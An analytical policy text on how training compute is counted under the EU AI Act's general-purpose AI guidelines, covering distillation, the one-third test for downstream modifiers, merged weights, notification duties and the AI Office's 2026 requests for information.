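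It is less clear which students Section 2.2 covers. A student that starts from the teacher's weights is plainly a development of the teacher's pretraining run. A student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has its own large pretraining run, which should begin a new lifecycle under the Commission's definition. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) explicitly treated any model that the same company built with another large pretraining run as distinct. The final guidelines dropped that sentence but still date a model's lifecycle from the start of such a run. The best reading is that a student with its own full pretraining run is a separate model, though the mention of distillation gives the Commission room to disagree.

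Meta's Llama 4 family includes a separate student, Maverick. When Meta launched the family in April 2025, it described Behemoth as Maverick's teacher and said it had distilled Maverick during pretraining, a method it calls codistillation. For most of its training data, Maverick learned to match probabilities computed in the forward passes of Behemoth's own training. For the rest, Meta ran Behemoth separately.

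With 288 billion active parameters, Behemoth needs about 576 billion operations to process a token in a forward pass, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Maverick's 22 trillion tokens. That is almost six times the compute of Maverick's own training. But the shared passes were part of training the teacher, so they fall under the exclusion. Meta needed separate passes for less than half of the data, and these took at most 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding Maverick's 2.2 × 10^24 gives no more than 8.6 × 10^24, which is under the threshold but close enough for the 30% margin to reach it. If Meta had trained Behemoth first and then run it again over all of Maverick's data, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10^25, even though the resulting student could be identical.

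Maverick is unlikely to count as part of Behemoth under Section 2.2. It had its own pretraining run, and Meta released it while Behemoth was still training, so it is hard to describe as a later development of the Behemoth run.

A teacher that never leaves the company may still count as placed on the market, because the Commission includes models that the provider uses for internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others (Section 3.1.2). The guidelines have no example of a teacher used only to make a student. A company could argue that making a student is ordinary research and development, and the Commission could answer that the student would not exist without the teacher. If the Commission took that view, the company would owe the systemic-risk duties for the teacher, whatever the student's status.

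During post-training, DeepSeek distilled specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro into the final model. Because the specialists were teachers, Annex A.1 seems to let DeepSeek exclude the compute used to specialize them. The shared pretraining still counts, assuming the final model started from it, and so does the compute used to generate the specialists' private outputs for the final model and to train it on them. Even the compute that counts could use up the model's 3% margin below 10^25 FLOP.

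This gives developers an easy way to lower the count. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a company's model counts in full, but if the company trains a copy instead and distils it back into the original, only the distillation counts. Annex A.1 even extends the exclusion to cases where the parent "coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, that would let a provider distil a model from its own earlier version and leave out the earlier version's pretraining. The Commission cannot have intended this, because Annex A.1 always counts compute that updates the model's parameters. The Commission could similarly close the gap for copies by treating the copy as a stage of the same model under Section 2.2, but it has not published a position on this. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a news item from a digital-policy project,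 reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies and expects to continue doing so. DeepSeek, or any company in its position, could settle the question in that dialogue.

### Distilling another company's model

A second developer that uses an open model as the teacher for its own student is the provider of a new model. Section 2.2 does not connect the student to the teacher, because it covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf. The developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate private outputs with the teacher. To calculate the compute for those outputs, it needs the teacher's active parameters, which it can look up. It does not need the teacher's training compute, although it could often calculate this for an open model.

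If the developer instead starts from someone else's small model and uses the teacher's answers only to fine-tune it, the student is a modified version of that model, and the developer's status depends on the rules for modifiers. Those rules compare the developer's training compute with the small model's, so the size of the teacher makes no difference.

With a closed teacher, the developer usually knows neither the training compute nor the number of active parameters. For the total, this matters less than one might expect. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a closed model with 500 billion active parameters. Writing the answers took

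2 × (500 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 0.2% of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher were five times larger than the developer had guessed, the answers would still add only 1%. To add 10%, the developer would need about 500 million answers. Such a collection could be very valuable to the student, since it can concentrate on the tasks the teacher does best, and it would barely register in the FLOP count.

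OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs without permission. Whether or not the accusations are true, permission does not affect the compute count. The test in Annex A.1 is only whether the synthetic data are publicly accessible, so a developer that broke a company's terms of use would count the same forward passes as a paying customer with the company's consent. Any breach is a matter for contract or other law. The forward passes would not count if someone had already posted the same outputs in a public dataset.

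### Distillation in the US state laws

California's SB 53 has no clause on distillation. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For a student trained from random weights, the count is therefore the compute used in its own training. A student made by pruning the teacher's weights looks more like a modification of the teacher, so its count would also include the teacher's original run.

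The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, extended the definition of a frontier model to models distilled from one, as long as the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It did not add the teacher's FLOP to the student's. The spending condition excluded hobbyists and small firms. Legislators later amended the act, so the enacted law may treat distillation differently.

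### Should the teacher's compute count?

The argument for counting distillation is that it transfers capability using a small fraction of the compute needed to create it. The 8-billion-parameter student in the example takes less than 2% of its teacher's compute, and it will probably be more capable than a model trained with the same compute on ordinary text alone. In that case, its FLOP count understates its abilities. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation in February 2025 among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. Ansari makes a related point that compression gives models that run on consumer hardware abilities that once needed a data centre.

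The exclusion also fits poorly with the Commission's general rule, because the teacher's training contributed to the student's capabilities. The Commission counts the training behind weights that a provider reuses, so a company can avoid the larger figure by passing on the same knowledge as text instead.

Adding the teacher's compute would create worse distortions, though. A company that distilled 50 students from a teacher above 10^25 FLOP would have 50 more models presumed to pose systemic risk, including ones small enough for a phone. The total would depend heavily on which model a student learned from and would be a poor measure of what the student could do. A student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers would be assigned the same teacher compute as one trained on a billion, and there is no agreed formula for apportioning it. Teachers can themselves be distilled from other models,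 so a provider would also have to decide how many generations to trace.

Outsiders often could not add a closed teacher's training compute to the student's, because the teacher's provider usually keeps that figure secret and has no obvious reason to share it with a competitor. Much recent web text also comes from chatbots, so almost every new model learns to some small degree from the output of several closed models.

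These objections are strongest when the student is distilled from another company's model. A company that built the teacher knows how much compute it took, chose to use that compute, and may have built the teacher mainly to produce students. For that company, a clear rule in Section 2.2 that its students share the teacher's status would help more than changing the count, particularly if the rule included a minimum size similar to New York's spending condition.

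For other students, the EU relies on the Commission's power to put a model below the threshold in the stricter class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves that class for models whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The Commission can use this power only if someone notices the student, and the stricter duties start only when it informs the provider of its decision (Section 2.3.4). By then, people may already have downloaded an open student's weights.

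## Fine-tuning by a second developer

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and release the result, for instance to improve its Polish or its knowledge of tax law. The original developer cannot document these later changes, and few of the people making them could document the original model. In Section 3.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission calls these second developers downstream modifiers and treats some of them as providers themselves.

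### The one-third test

A developer that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of significant change. It borrowed the significant-change test from its guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul of its performance, purpose or type.

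The one-third share is only indicative, so the Commission can treat a change below it as significant or one above it as trivial. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* instead presents the share as a firm condition.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third (FLOP) | Equivalent in training tokens | Line if the original figure is unknown (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
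| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 11 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 12 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 |

If a modifier trains all of a model's weights, the number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out. The test then depends only on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission intended this, so that modifiers would be treated equally whatever the size of the model they start from. As a side effect, a model trained on more text can be modified more before the modifier crosses the threshold. A company could train Qwen3 8B on 11 trillion new tokens without crossing it, but would cross it for Llama 3.1 405B, a model 50 times larger, after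 5.2 trillion.

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at which anyone modifying an ordinary general-purpose model would become a provider. This was a third of the 10^22 FLOP threshold it then suggested for the models themselves. For DeepSeek-V3, the final rule's threshold for modifiers is more than 300 times higher than the draft's.

If the original model is not classed as a systemic-risk model, a developer that becomes a provider by modifying it must supply documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data only for its own modification. It also needs an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

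### When the original figure is missing

The last column of the table applies when the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

When the original training compute is unknown, the threshold for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size falls by a factor of about 33, from 1.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier could then train on only 150 billion tokens before reaching it, instead of 4.9 trillion. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would fall by a factor of less than four.

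This penalises modifiers for something they do not control. Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption do not have to document training compute, so their modifiers depend on what the provider chooses to publish. The modifier of an open model can always find the total and active parameter counts in the model's files, but usually lacks the token count, which is also needed to calculate the compute.

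Without Kimi K3's token count, a modifier cannot tell which of the two fallback lines applies. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so the higher line corresponds to about 5.3 trillion tokens of further training and the lower one to about 53 billion. The higher line is the better guess because K3 is probably over the threshold, but a modifier that used it would be relying on a classification it cannot check.

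The Commission also does not say whether a modifier may use someone else's estimate of the original model's training compute. One third of Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the fallback. A modifier has good reason to use such an estimate and document it, since Annex A.2 accepts any method that is accurate enough.

### Thomson 1

Few modifiers publish their compute in a form that fits the guidelines. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) does so for two models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company started from two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, and updated all the weights.

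The work on the larger model had three parts. In continued pretraining, the model learned from large amounts of new text. In preference training, it learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning came last, and separate models scored the answers. Chen and colleagues calculated the compute from the number of chips and their running time, as in Annex A.2.1, using a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each Nvidia B200 chip.

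| Stage of Thomson-1.0-Large | Chips | Chip-hours | Assumed utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Preference training (two stages) | 64 | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 13,300 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 30,800 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Judge models during reinforcement learning | 32 | 6,400 | 35% and 56% | 2.6 × 10^22 |
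| Total | | 87,800 | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The smaller model took 35,200 chip-hours and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, including the judges, made up 44% of the larger model's total, whereas all post-training took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours.

The totals are probably too high. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation while training the smaller model and applied the same rates to the larger one. Their 85% utilisation for continued pretraining is about twice the share of peak speed that Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B, so it may be the share of time the chips were busy. If utilisation were 30% at every stage, the larger model's total would be 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Chen and colleagues mention the architecture-based method as a cross-check but give no result from it.

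Chen and colleagues conclude that neither model is in the systemic-risk class because their own compute is far below 10^25 FLOP. The conclusion is almost certainly right, but the calculation omits the compute used to train the original Qwen model, which counts toward the cumulative total under Annex A.1. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, that training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson's training brings the total to 4.1 × 10^24. The total would reach 10^25 only if Alibaba had used about 94 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

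They do not compare their compute with one third of the original's. On the same assumption of 36 trillion tokens, the larger Thomson model took about 13% of the original's compute, well under one third. It would exceed one third only if Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5-397B on fewer than 13.5 trillion tokens. That is unlikely, because Epoch's figure for Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024, implies about 18 trillion.

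It is harder to tell whether the smaller model falls below the one-third threshold. Its modification used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a third of the original training compute if Qwen3.6-35B took more than 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With 36 trillion training tokens, that would require at least 2.3 billion active parameters. With 3 billion, the modification would be about 25% of the original compute.

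If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the original compute, the answer for both models would change, because the larger model's compute is 14 times the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the smaller model's is five times. Even the lower estimate for the larger model, which assumes 30% utilisation, is six times the threshold. Thomson Reuters could argue that it needs only a safe lower bound for Qwen's compute to show that its own share is under one third. That argument fits the rule's purpose, but the Commission has not endorsed it. Under the AI Office's draft, the larger model's compute would have been about 140 times the threshold.

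### The same total, with different results

Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

The modifier used only 22% as much compute as the original model, so the indicative criterion does not make it a provider. The original company's total is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because Section 2.2 counts only later work by the provider or on its behalf. Neither of them clearly has to notify the Commission.

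Now suppose that the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier's compute is 37.5% of the original's, so the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. Under Annex A.1, its cumulative total includes the compute behind the weights it started from, so the Act presumes that its model poses systemic risk. The modifier would have to notify the Commission, although it used little more than a quarter of the total compute.

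One can reasonably argue that someone should be responsible in the first case too. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a reading that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also considers likely, and the presumption applies to a model regardless of who trained it. The Commission could treat pushing a model over the threshold as a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider despite its small share of the compute.

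The drafting history weakens that argument. The AI Office's draft had a clause for this situation that made the modifier a provider of a systemic-risk model if the original model was below the threshold, the combined compute was above it, and the modifier knew or should have known the original model's compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to. The final guidelines omit this clause, and a modifier could reasonably infer that the Commission decided against it.

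The gap is limited to originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below 7.5 × 10^24, a modification large enough to bring the total to 10^25 always exceeds one third of the original. Qwen2.5 72B, estimated at 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, estimated at 9.7 × 10^24, fall in this range. A modification as large as Thomson's would bring V4-Pro to 1.02 × 10^25 with less than 5% of its original compute. A modifier could add up to 3.2 × 10^24 to V4-Pro, reaching almost 1.3 × 10^25, without meeting the indicative sign.

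Chen and colleagues expect to build later generations on the checkpoints from earlier rounds. If each round used 13% of the original model's compute, three rounds would pass the one-third threshold, but Section 3.2 does not specify whether a modifier's rounds count together. They should, because splitting a training run into stages does not make the change smaller. The answer is less obvious when three unrelated developers each modify the previous one's model. They may not know how much compute the others used, and each could call the version it downloaded the original.

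### Merged weights

Developers can also combine models without much training by averaging the weights of two or more versions. Annex A.1 requires the provider of a merged model to include the compute behind all the original weights. Merging two separately pretrained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, though the averaging itself takes almost no compute.

Developers usually merge versions of the same original model. Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3, each of which took an extra 10^23 FLOP. Counting the shared pretraining once gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting it for each version gives 6.8 × 10^24. The Commission does not explain which figure is right. Counting the pretraining once is more sensible, because DeepSeek performed those operations only once.

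Someone who merges other people's models will rarely become a provider under the one-third test, because averaging weights uses almost no training compute. The same is true of someone who only converts a model's weights to lower precision and republishes them. The rule on merged weights therefore mostly affects companies that merge their own models. For other people's models, it leaves the same gap as the case of 9 × 10^24 plus 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

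### The Californian alternative

California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications, however small their share, to the original training compute and compares the total with 10^26 FLOP. If the same developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25, the model would exceed that threshold.

California's law is less clear about second developers. It counts modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model but is not explicit about whether someone else may have trained that model. If that is allowed, a second developer that added 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B would have a total of 5.1 × 10^25, about half of California's threshold. The same work, however, would put it at the EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a systemic-risk model.

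Adding all the compute together closes the gap in the European test, but it could make someone responsible for a systemic-risk model after an afternoon spent fine-tuning a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP. California mostly avoids this problem through its higher threshold and its revenue condition. If the Commission brought back the clause from the draft, it would need some other minimum to protect small modifiers.

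### When the original developer excludes the EU

Section 3.1.3 covers the case where one company releases a model outside the EU and another builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The original developer is still the provider of the model unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use on the EU market, including use in other companies' products. If it has, the company that sells the product becomes the provider of the model.

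No compute test applies if the original developer has excluded the EU. Suppose a Spanish company fine-tunes such a model on a billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, and sells it inside a tutoring app. The company would normally be far below the one-third threshold, but in this case it is responsible for the whole model, including training that it knows nothing about. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

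The terms for Llama 4 don't seem to meet this standard. Meta's acceptable use policy withholds the licence for the family's multimodal models, which include Scout and Maverick, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt from this restriction. The policy therefore allows an American company to build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to people in Europe. Because Meta has excluded some licensees but not the EU market, it probably remains the provider when such an app goes on sale there.

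A European company that builds Llama 4 into its own product is in a weaker position. It has no licence, and Meta could argue that it clearly excluded this use. The company might then be the model's provider.

Section 3.1.3 covers models built into other products. It does not cover a modifier that fine-tunes an excluded model and uploads the new weights to a repository open to European users. If nobody had placed the model on the EU market before, the modifier appears to be doing so, because the Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available there. Under the one-third test, however, a modifier that did only a little fine-tuning would not seem to be the provider. The modifier should probably still expect to be the provider, because otherwise an exclusion clause and a small amount of fine-tuning would together leave the model without a provider.

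### Large changes from little compute

Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Thomson-1.0-Large averaged 78.5 across the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' comparison, against 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. Its score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on a test of long legal tasks done with tools, and from 53.0 to 75.3 on questions about very long documents. Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of the final training run at less than $450,000 and claim that the run made up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading companies.

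These scores come from the developer's own evaluation, partly on benchmarks that only Thomson Reuters holds. The gains were uneven, and coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 while maths barely changed. Better contract review is not a systemic risk, but Chen and colleagues believe their method would work in other fields. A developer who used the same amount of compute to train more worrying capabilities would also be well under the one-third threshold.

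A much smaller intervention in the same project is more troubling. Before the main training, the team spent 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP (about 210 chip-hours) on changing the Qwen model's values, which is about 1/7,000 of the original model's estimated compute. The model's political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, as intended. But its adversarial testing score fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and its robustness score, which includes refusing to rely on an overruled precedent, fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The average across all other benchmarks hardly changed. The main training later brought the adversarial score back to 93.4, but a less careful developer could have stopped before that step.

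The European Commission calls the one-third criterion "primarily forward-looking". It acknowledges in Section 3.2 that few modifications meet the criterion now, expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute, and says it may change its approach. In April 2025, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the criterion applies to almost nobody. It does little to address the complaint that changes made with a small amount of compute can matter, because a 210-hour change will stay far below one third however much compute other modifiers use. Lowering the fraction would not help much either. A threshold low enough to include that change would also include many harmless ones, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls measuring fine-tuning compute impractical because developers fine-tune the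 same model many times, often outside the original company.

The Commission justifies the modifier's duties for systemic-risk models by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own risk assessment. Meta, for example, would have to consider how easily others could fine-tune away the safeguards of Llama 3.1 405B. Below 10^25 FLOP, the original provider has no such duty, so nobody has to assess what a small modification does to a model like DeepSeek-V3.

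## How compute figures are reported and checked

The totals in the preceding sections come from developers' reports or outsiders' estimates. For enforcement, the Commission relies first on the provider's own estimate of cumulative compute, which the provider must submit only if the model exceeds, or will exceed, 10^25 FLOP.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or it learns that the model will. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold, because the Commission wants a compute forecast before pretraining begins.

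Suppose a company plans to pretrain a model with 50 billion active parameters on 28 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and to use another 6 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9.0 × 10^24 is under the threshold, so the company does not have to submit a notification, but it should keep comparing its actual and expected compute with the threshold during training and after release. Halfway through the run, it decides to add 4 trillion tokens, which take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and raise the forecast to 1.02 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts with that decision, although the model will not reach the threshold until much later.

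The notification must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The company in the example would report 1.0 × 10^25, which appears to be exactly on the threshold, although the presumption applies only above it. The second digit also suggests more precision than the Commission requires, since the estimate may be off by 30%. The AI Office will often learn more from the description of the method than from the figure.

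The guidelines contain no instruction for providers to include the token count or chip-hours behind the compute figure. A provider contesting the classification has a reason to add them, because the Commission strongly advises it to include details such as the number of parameters and training examples.

The Commission expected providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 about models they were already training or planning on that date. It may not yet have a figure for the four open models that exceed 10^25 FLOP on pretraining alone, because the deadline for older models is in 2027. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 came out in 2026, so their developers had to notify the Commission if the models were over the threshold. Outsiders may never see what either developer reported, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information from providers (Section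 5.2).

### Exempt models and undocumented figures

A provider normally records a model's training compute in the technical documentation it keeps for the AI Office. Free and open-source models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from that documentation.

| Model | Estimate and monitor compute | Record compute in the technical documentation | Notify the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source, below 10^25 FLOP | Yes, under the guidelines | No | No |
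| Any other licence, below 10^25 FLOP | Yes, under the guidelines | Yes, under the Act | No |
| Any licence, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, under the guidelines | Yes, under the Act | Yes, under the Act |

The first row is circular. The provider does not have to document its compute because the model is below 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence for that is the same compute figure it does not have to document.

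The guidelines partly make up for this. The Commission asks all providers, including those of open models, to estimate and monitor their compute and to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties (Annex A.2). An exempt provider that follows this advice will have a record of its compute even without the rest of the technical documentation. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and unless the AI Office asks for the record, it cannot distinguish a provider that carefully estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one that never made an estimate.

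The exemption also makes it harder for the AI Office to ask for compute figures, because an exempt provider outside the EU does not need a representative there. The Office may have to write to a company in Hangzhou or Seoul that has no legal presence in Europe.

For most open models, this gap matters little. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the threshold, which anyone can calculate from its report. The gap matters for models near the threshold and for models without a published token count, and Kimi K3 may be both. Publishing the count is voluntary, so a developer that wanted to avoid questions about its compute could leave the count out of its next report and keep the exemption.

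The Commission could close most of the gap by asking exempt providers to publish their estimated total training compute. This would take them little extra work, because the Commission already expects them to have an estimate.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues, and these may intensify now that it has enforcement powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission-backed code of practice is a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's obligations. Providers that have not signed it can expect more requests for information (Section 5.1), because the Office knows less about how they comply.

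If a dialogue does not settle the matter, the Office can send a formal request. Mondaq explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask for a provider's documentation and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The power to ask for additional information matters most for an exempt open model, which may have no documentation. The Commission could argue that it needs the token count, the chip-hours and the volume of generated data to establish whether the systemic-risk duties apply. Wilson Sonsini warns that providers can face fines for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately.

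When the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lists the access it can demand:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

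The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, after considering whether they had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

These powers are strong but poorly suited to counting FLOP. The hosting infrastructure runs the finished model, and the records of the training run are probably elsewhere. Source code may show the planned size of the run but not how long it lasted. The Commission can download an open model's weights, as anyone can. An evaluation can establish whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which is the ground for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. To find out how much compute was used, the Commission depends on its information requests.

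If the Commission finds that a model crossed the threshold and its provider failed to report this, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider (Section 2.3.4). The stricter duties then apply from the day the model met the threshold, so a provider that went a year without notifying the Commission would have been in breach for that year.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and it can be a large part of a small lab's income or exceed it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The implementing act sets a five-year limitation period for penalties, which gives providers a good reason to keep the records behind an estimate for at least that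 long.

In serious cases, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works much better for a model behind a paid interface than for an open one, because the provider of an open model cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

### Tip-offs

The Commission has also opened channels for people to report information it lacks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

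The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable one for checking compute figures. A few employees know how many tokens a model was trained on, how much synthetic data the company discarded and how long the chips ran, and most of this cannot be recovered from the released weights. A company that builds on the model can also complain, but it must give reasons and usually knows only what is public.

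The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the Commission a qualified alert, which can lead to a designation. The panel could base an alert on a published estimate of a model's compute. It can also base one on the model's capabilities, which the experts can test when the weights are public.

### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, five days before the date Mondaq gives. His firm, Prighter, represents model providers, so he is in a good position to know the date.

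The accounts also differ on who received which questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the questions on copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported her interview. Her version is more credible because she heads the work, and it fits Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which reports that the Commission confirmed more than 30 requests in total.

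The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that Virkkunen did not name. Chinese developers made many of the largest open models, so the requests may have reached some of the companies whose figures are closest to the threshold.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Compute may still have mattered indirectly. Mätzler writes that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, and that it sent extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models. The Office must therefore have had some idea of which recipients had such models. A provider that received the extra questions but believed its model was below 10^25 FLOP would have had good reason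 to reply with its own estimate.

The Office called the document a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer simple requests about AI systems, although the Office can fine them for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 91 applies instead, and the Rhein-Zeitung describes the requests as binding. A provider that ignored the request because of its title would be taking a risk.

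On 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding of infringement. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on external evaluations, which suggests it was focused more on testing models than on counting operations. On 2 December, Mätzler was still writing about what the requests showed about the Office's expectations.

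Providers have a poor record on another reporting duty, which requires all of them to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, concludes that most of the summaries lack sufficient detail and that many are very hard to find. Nobody outside the Commission can check notified compute in this way, because the notifications, unlike the summaries, are not public.

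### The list of systemic-risk models

*Article 52* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The July 2025 guidelines and the accompanying questions and answers do not name any models or link to a list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one since.

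A list would be useful even without FLOP figures. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro were missing from it, outsiders could infer that DeepSeek puts the model's cumulative total at or below 10^25, or that the Commission accepted DeepSeek's arguments against the classification. They could then ask how a total at or below 10^25 fits with a pretraining estimate of 9.7 × 10^24. Anyone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 could also use the list to see which of the two fallback thresholds applies.

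### What outsiders can check

Anyone can work out an open model's active parameter count from its files, so a developer cannot misstate it for long. The weights may also show which model another was fine-tuned from, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals. But they do not record how many tokens the model was trained on or how many hours the chips ran.

Outsiders depend on the developer for chip-hours, but they can check whether the reported figure is consistent with a compute estimate based on the model's architecture. Dividing the estimate by the chip-hours gives the average speed at which each chip must have run.

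| Model | Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) | Reported chip-hours | Implied speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 341 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.788 million | 327 | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million | 262 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 250 | 25% |
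| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | 227 | 23% |

All five results are plausible because they are below the speeds Meta measured while training Llama 3.1 405B. An implied speed above the chip's peak would mean that at least one published number was wrong.

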